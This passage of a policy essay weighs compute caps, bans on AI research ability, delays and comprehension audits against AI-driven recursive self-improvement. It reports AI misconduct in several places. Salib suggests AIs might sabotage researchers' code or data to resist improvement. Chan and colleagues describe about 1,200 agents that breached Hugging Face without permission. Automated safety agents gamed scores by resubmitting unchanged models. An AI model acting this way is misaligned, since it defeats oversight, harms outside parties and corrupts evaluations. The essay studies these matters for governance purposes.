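Meters are the least intrusive of these but would probably work poorly for this task. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, so it may look much like serving customers. An AI coding a research experiment uses chips the same way a customer's coding assistant does. Only the content of the work distinguishes them, so inspectors would need much the same records as for a use limit.

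Auditors could use a company's accounts to subtract the chip time it sold from the total it had, which would give an upper bound on the chip time it used for its own research. Companies can produce such figures, as the stock exchange documents used by Denain and Wu show. The total would have to include rented chips, since Anthropic and Google, for example, rent capacity from SpaceX. Auditors would also have to check that customers weren't running experiments on the company's behalf.

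None of IFP's four methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology. Within one country, the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce a cap, but an international agreement signed today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. The methods also don't work on undeclared data centres, so governments would need intelligence agencies to look for them with satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales.

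### When would one lever make the other unnecessary?

The production function allows a rough comparison. Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 1,000. A government could cut experimental compute to a tenth of today's level, limit AI research ability so that research labour grows only tenfold, or do both. The table shows the resulting pace of algorithmic progress as a multiple of today's, assuming that labour and compute have equal weight and that ideas don't get harder to find.

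| ρ | No limits | Experiments cut to a tenth | Labour limited to ten times today's | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 32 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 0.61 (Whitfill and Wu's result for raw compute) | 330 | 320 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

If ρ is −0.2 or lower, cutting experiments slows research more than limiting labour does. If ρ is zero or higher, limiting labour works better, and at 0.61 even a 90% cut in experiments makes almost no difference. The comparison overstates how well a compute cap would work, because a 90% cut would be far harsher than the caps Aguirre proposes.

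A cap on computing power and a limit on research ability also cover each other's gaps. A limit on research ability leaves companies free to buy more chips with the money their AI earns or attracts. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In the earlier made-up example, freezing chips and data would cut the total feedback from 1.05 to 0.7, and the acceleration would fade. But a freeze on chips alone doesn't stop AI researchers from making better AI with the hardware they already have. If research labour can easily replace chips and the returns to research are above 1, the feedback loop could still sustain itself.

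A limit on research ability would be redundant if the compute cap covered the computing power used for experiments and for running AI researchers as well as for training, ρ was well below zero, and the agency lowered the cap as fast as algorithms improved. A compute cap would be redundant if people reliably kept doing an essential part of the research and the government didn't mind companies speeding up progress by buying chips.

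Since nobody knows ρ, it would be risky to rely on only a compute cap or only a limit on research ability. Combining a loose cap with a limit on research ability would be less burdensome than a harsh cap. The cap would apply to each frontier company's total research compute and be loose enough for auditors to check roughly from accounts and chip records. If evaluators then underestimated a model's research ability, the company would have only a fixed number of chips with which to exploit the mistake.

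## Is research ability the right target for a prohibition?

Even if auditors could enforce a limit on research ability, a government would have to justify singling that ability out. A prohibition is principled if it passes four tests:

- Its line follows the cause of the harm.
- It catches little that is harmless.
- It misses little that is dangerous.
- Different officials would apply it the same way to the same facts.

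The alcohol limit for drivers does well on most of these. Alcohol causes crashes, the limit bothers few safe drivers, and two police officers with working breath-testers will get the same reading. The limit misses drivers who are tired or looking at their phones, but other laws cover them.

The main alternatives to banning gains in research ability are banning superintelligence, which ControlAI campaigns for, and having no ban. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, which would be milder than banning it.

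| Test | Ban on gains in research ability | Ban on superintelligence | No ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cause | Yes, if the danger is the speed of progress | Yes, if the danger is what the finished system can do | Draws no line |
| Catches little that is harmless | Doubtful, because general models tend to improve at everything together | Yes, because nobody has built one | Catches nothing |
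| Misses little that is dangerous | Misses dangerous models that are poor AI researchers | Misses every danger short of superintelligence | Relies on existing laws and company policies |
| Officials apply it the same way | Doubtful with today's tests | Easy today, hard once models approach the line | Nothing to apply |

A ban on superintelligence has almost no downside while superintelligence is far away, but it may take effect too late. If progress speeds up as much as the ban's supporters fear, a model clearly below the ban's threshold and one clearly above it could be only months apart. A limit on research ability would take effect earlier, but officials would have to apply it to models that people already use for other work. Having no ban makes sense if recursive self-improvement will fade by itself, which the best current estimate suggests but can't establish.

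### The argument, premise by premise

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the strongest case for the target in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work-in-progress note from January 2026. MacAskill calls the ability to do AI research, including chip design, "the most worrying capability". The argument has five premises:

1. If years of AI progress arrived within months, the result could be serious and irreversible harm.
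2. AI that can do AI research would make progress speed up that much.
3. Gains in other skills would not.
4. Officials can tell gains in research ability from other gains well enough to enforce a rule.
5. The harm avoided would outweigh the benefits lost.

If all five are true, governments should prohibit large gains in research ability and leave other gains alone.

Jeremy Howard comes closest to rejecting the first premise. In the thread that Willison quotes, he worries about an imbalance of power rather than speed, and would prefer to open recursive self-improvement to everyone. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, take the other side in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They expect very fast progress to outrun society's ability to adapt, weaken human oversight and erode checks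 on power. But they also note that AI might become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

Sceptics about explosive growth reject the second premise. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than company researchers. The sample probably overstates the concern, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some of the participants had published on the subject.

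The evidence on this premise is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates that the returns to research are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. Without other bottlenecks, returns that high would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, but a shortage of chips for experiments could limit that speedup.

Economists who study how revenue from AI feeds back into AI progress challenge the third premise, because AI can earn money with ordinary skills, and that money buys chips. MacAskill concedes part of this by including chip design.

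The fourth premise is the weakest. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split over red lines, and a reader of MacAskill's note doubted that anyone could draw a clear one. MacAskill replies that financial fraud is illegal even though no law can specify every form of it. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so inspectors could test models throughout training, and an international body could place supervisors inside each company.

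The comparison with fraud helps only partly. Fraud usually involves a lie, which a court can look for even in a scheme it has never seen. A company that trains a better general model may have nothing to hide, and today's tests of research taste can give contradictory results.

MacAskill offers two versions of the rule. In the first, companies need permission for any training run above a compute threshold and must agree not to try to improve the automation of AI research. Inspectors could check whether a company was trying to do so by examining its training data and practice tasks, but a company trying only to improve its coding product might produce a better AI researcher anyway. The second version makes it illegal to train a better AI researcher above the threshold, whatever the company intended. This covers unintended improvements, but the company may not learn that it has broken the law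 until it tests the finished model.

The fifth premise depends on the fourth. If officials can't separate research ability from general ability, the ban also stops progress in medicine and science, and so does more harm. IFP stresses the benefits of such progress and warns against slowing AI progress without careful thought.

### Would AI systems choose to improve themselves?

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, rejects a different part of the second premise. Classic accounts of AI risk assume that an AI with a goal would improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib argues that such an AI would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor.

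In Salib's example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into the right shape. It then trains a more capable successor using the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient, learns to value casting, and takes the metal. The successor makes more paper clips, but the outcome is a disaster by the first AI's goal of bending metal.

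Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it learns to recognise this danger, improve AI, and give a successor the goals it wants. Salib thinks these abilities get harder in that order. If so, an AI would see the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it could control its successor's goals. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

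That condition matters because in 2026 people order the improvements. Claude can speed up training code for an engineer without wanting a successor. Salib excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI, but he calls them a serious danger and warns that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves. AI systems would have to refuse or resist to stop people from doing this. Salib suggests the systems might add bugs to researchers' code or corrupt their data. That would slow the improvements, but it would also mean that people had lost control of their own research.

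If Salib is right, the Beijing statement's red line against self-improvement without human approval addresses the less likely case. A limit on research ability would also cover improvement that people ask for.

### Dangers that need no recursion

Some dangerous abilities emerge without recursive self-improvement. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, which could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in networks that people thought were highly secure. Anthropic attributed the model's unusual gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research.

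IFP reports that current models can design working viral genomes and beat human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Chan and colleagues write that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the company Hugging Face. They also worry that people with privileged access to the best models could use them to persuade key decision-makers.

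A ban on gains in research ability might have stopped Mythos Preview by accident, since it was also a much better AI researcher than earlier models. The ban would not stop a specialised genome model that could help design a virus but couldn't do AI research. MacAskill accepts this and adds engineered pathogens to the list of things a developer may not aim for. The addition is sensible, but the reason for it is that pathogens kill people, which is unrelated to AI research. A government would then need separate rules for separate dangers, as it does for drunk driving and using a phone while driving.

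This objection shows that a limit on research ability can't be the only rule, but the limit could still make the other rules work better. AI might speed up virus and vaccine design equally, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. Slower AI progress leaves more time to make and give those vaccines. It helps less with hacking, where attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI.

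### Safety research needs the same ability

A ban on AI systems that are better at research would also ban systems that are better at safety research. The best evidence of what safety research might lose is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026). They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, compliance with harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

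Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the scores and tried again. The agents could not train a model to imitate a stronger one, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents took about six hours on average to beat the best human idea on each of the seven. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

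The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' winning scores was the highest of roughly 150. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with an average of 20% for the researchers' methods. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of runs, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

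In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, close to the 72% that Anthropic's full alignment training achieved.

A ban on further gains in research ability would not have prevented any of this work, because Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 already existed. But it would rule out help from better models, which could be a large loss. All ten failures already had benchmarks, but the most worrying failures may not, and finding them could take a better researcher than any current model.

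Slower progress would also help safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if AI development goes twice as fast, each generation of models has only half as long to work on safety before the next replaces it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that automation may speed up safety research less than other AI research, because safety is harder to measure. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem with failures that appear only after days of work, since each experiment would take so long. Companies have very strong incentives to use automated researchers to make their models more capable, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025).

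### Could an exemption for safety research hold?

A capability limit conflicts with an exemption for safety research, because safety researchers can't use an ability that no model may have. To exempt this research, a government would have to allow at least one model above the limit and then keep people from using it for anything else.

It would be hard to tell whether they had. The agents in the August study searched for training methods that raised a score on safety benchmarks. If someone replaced those benchmarks with tests of experiment design, much the same system would help build a better AI researcher.

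In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more than regulators do and most projects involve both. It instead proposes requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research, perhaps 25%, and to publish the code and results with few exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models' capabilities would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals. The required share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it.

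Publication makes cheating unprofitable, but a useful training method would still spread to other laboratories. That spread might even strengthen the loop between them, as in Burtsev's model. The AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that putting 25% of compute into safety research would advance capabilities as much as putting another 5% into capability research. On that assumption, about a fifth of the exempt compute would in effect go to capability research. An exemption could probably work despite deliberate abuse, but the government would have to set the overall limit lower to offset these capability gains.

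### Who would remain free to build better researchers?

A ban that binds only some developers gives the rest an advantage, as critics of Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 complained. Field and colleagues most often heard concerns about power concentration and hidden acceleration inside companies. Seventeen of their 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep more of the best coding and research AIs for internal use. One thought that $100,000 of compute might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries, which would be a good reason not to sell customers access to the AI.

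MacAskill's proposal would concentrate power by design, because it would give an international project a monopoly on training AI that can automate AI research. If MacAskill is right that a small lead can become a decisive advantage, whoever controls the project could gain that advantage.

A national ban would not bind foreign developers. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and notes that Anthropic's analysis never mentions China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. A ban in the United States alone could therefore gain time, but probably not much more than a year.

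Having no ban could concentrate power too. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on governments and companies work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else, and a company with a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement might be able to. A ban would reduce this danger if it covered the leading companies' internal models, but would make it worse if it exempted those companies or a government laboratory.

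Officials could also misuse the rule. IFP wants any policy to avoid disadvantaging cautious companies and countries, and to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be abused. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could more easily punish a company it disliked through a subjective risk assessment than through a compute rule that applies to everyone. A limit on research ability could be abused in the same way as long as the tests of that ability are imprecise, so the fourth test of a principled rule also helps protect against abuse.

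### Keeping the target without a ban

A government could allow models that are better at AI research but delay their use for it. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would still have to decide which work counts as AI research, but they could check a model's age instead of measuring its ability.

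Each cycle of recursive improvement would then take at least nine months, so progress could not accelerate through shorter cycles. At Epoch AI's measured rate of progress, a nine-month-old model is 10 or 11 ECI points behind the newest. If each point adds 9% to research productivity, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate from survey answers that are probably inflated, researchers would be about 2.5 times as productive with the newest model as with the nine-month-old one. Companies would probably also release many models to the public before using them in their own research, which would reduce the concentration of power.

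Another option is to leave capability research alone and move compute from customers to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety work lowers the chance to 51%. Slowing capability research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point.

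The 75% is an assumption, and the result depends on how the company divides its compute. Gan finds that slowing capability research becomes the cheaper way to pay for safety once that research uses more than about 64% of compute. According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

Comprehension audits would instead limit research to what people can understand. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) had recommended that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that would check this. A team would get short notice and face perhaps 90 minutes of questions. Between them, its members would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their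 choices. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, which nobody fully understands.

If the team failed, the company would have to pause the research and any system that depended on it, including internal versions. After repeated failures, a department could lose its right to release anything. The auditors would need to check only a sample of projects. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% would fail, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

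Bodkin and colleagues found signs that human review is already becoming less thorough in open-source AI projects. From early 2024 to mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for code that showed signs of AI use and by 54% for other code. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

The audits address the loss of human oversight more directly than a ban on research ability would, but they do less to slow AI progress. A set of practice problems could pass an audit because the team fully understands it, even if it makes the next model a far better AI researcher.

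Audits may also be easier to agree on. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency measures, even though they disagreed about red lines. But no company has tried a comprehension audit. The grades would depend on the auditors' judgement, and companies in a race would have reasons to weaken the standard. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot at a frontier laboratory, without binding restrictions, which would at least show how much of the laboratory's research its own staff can still explain.
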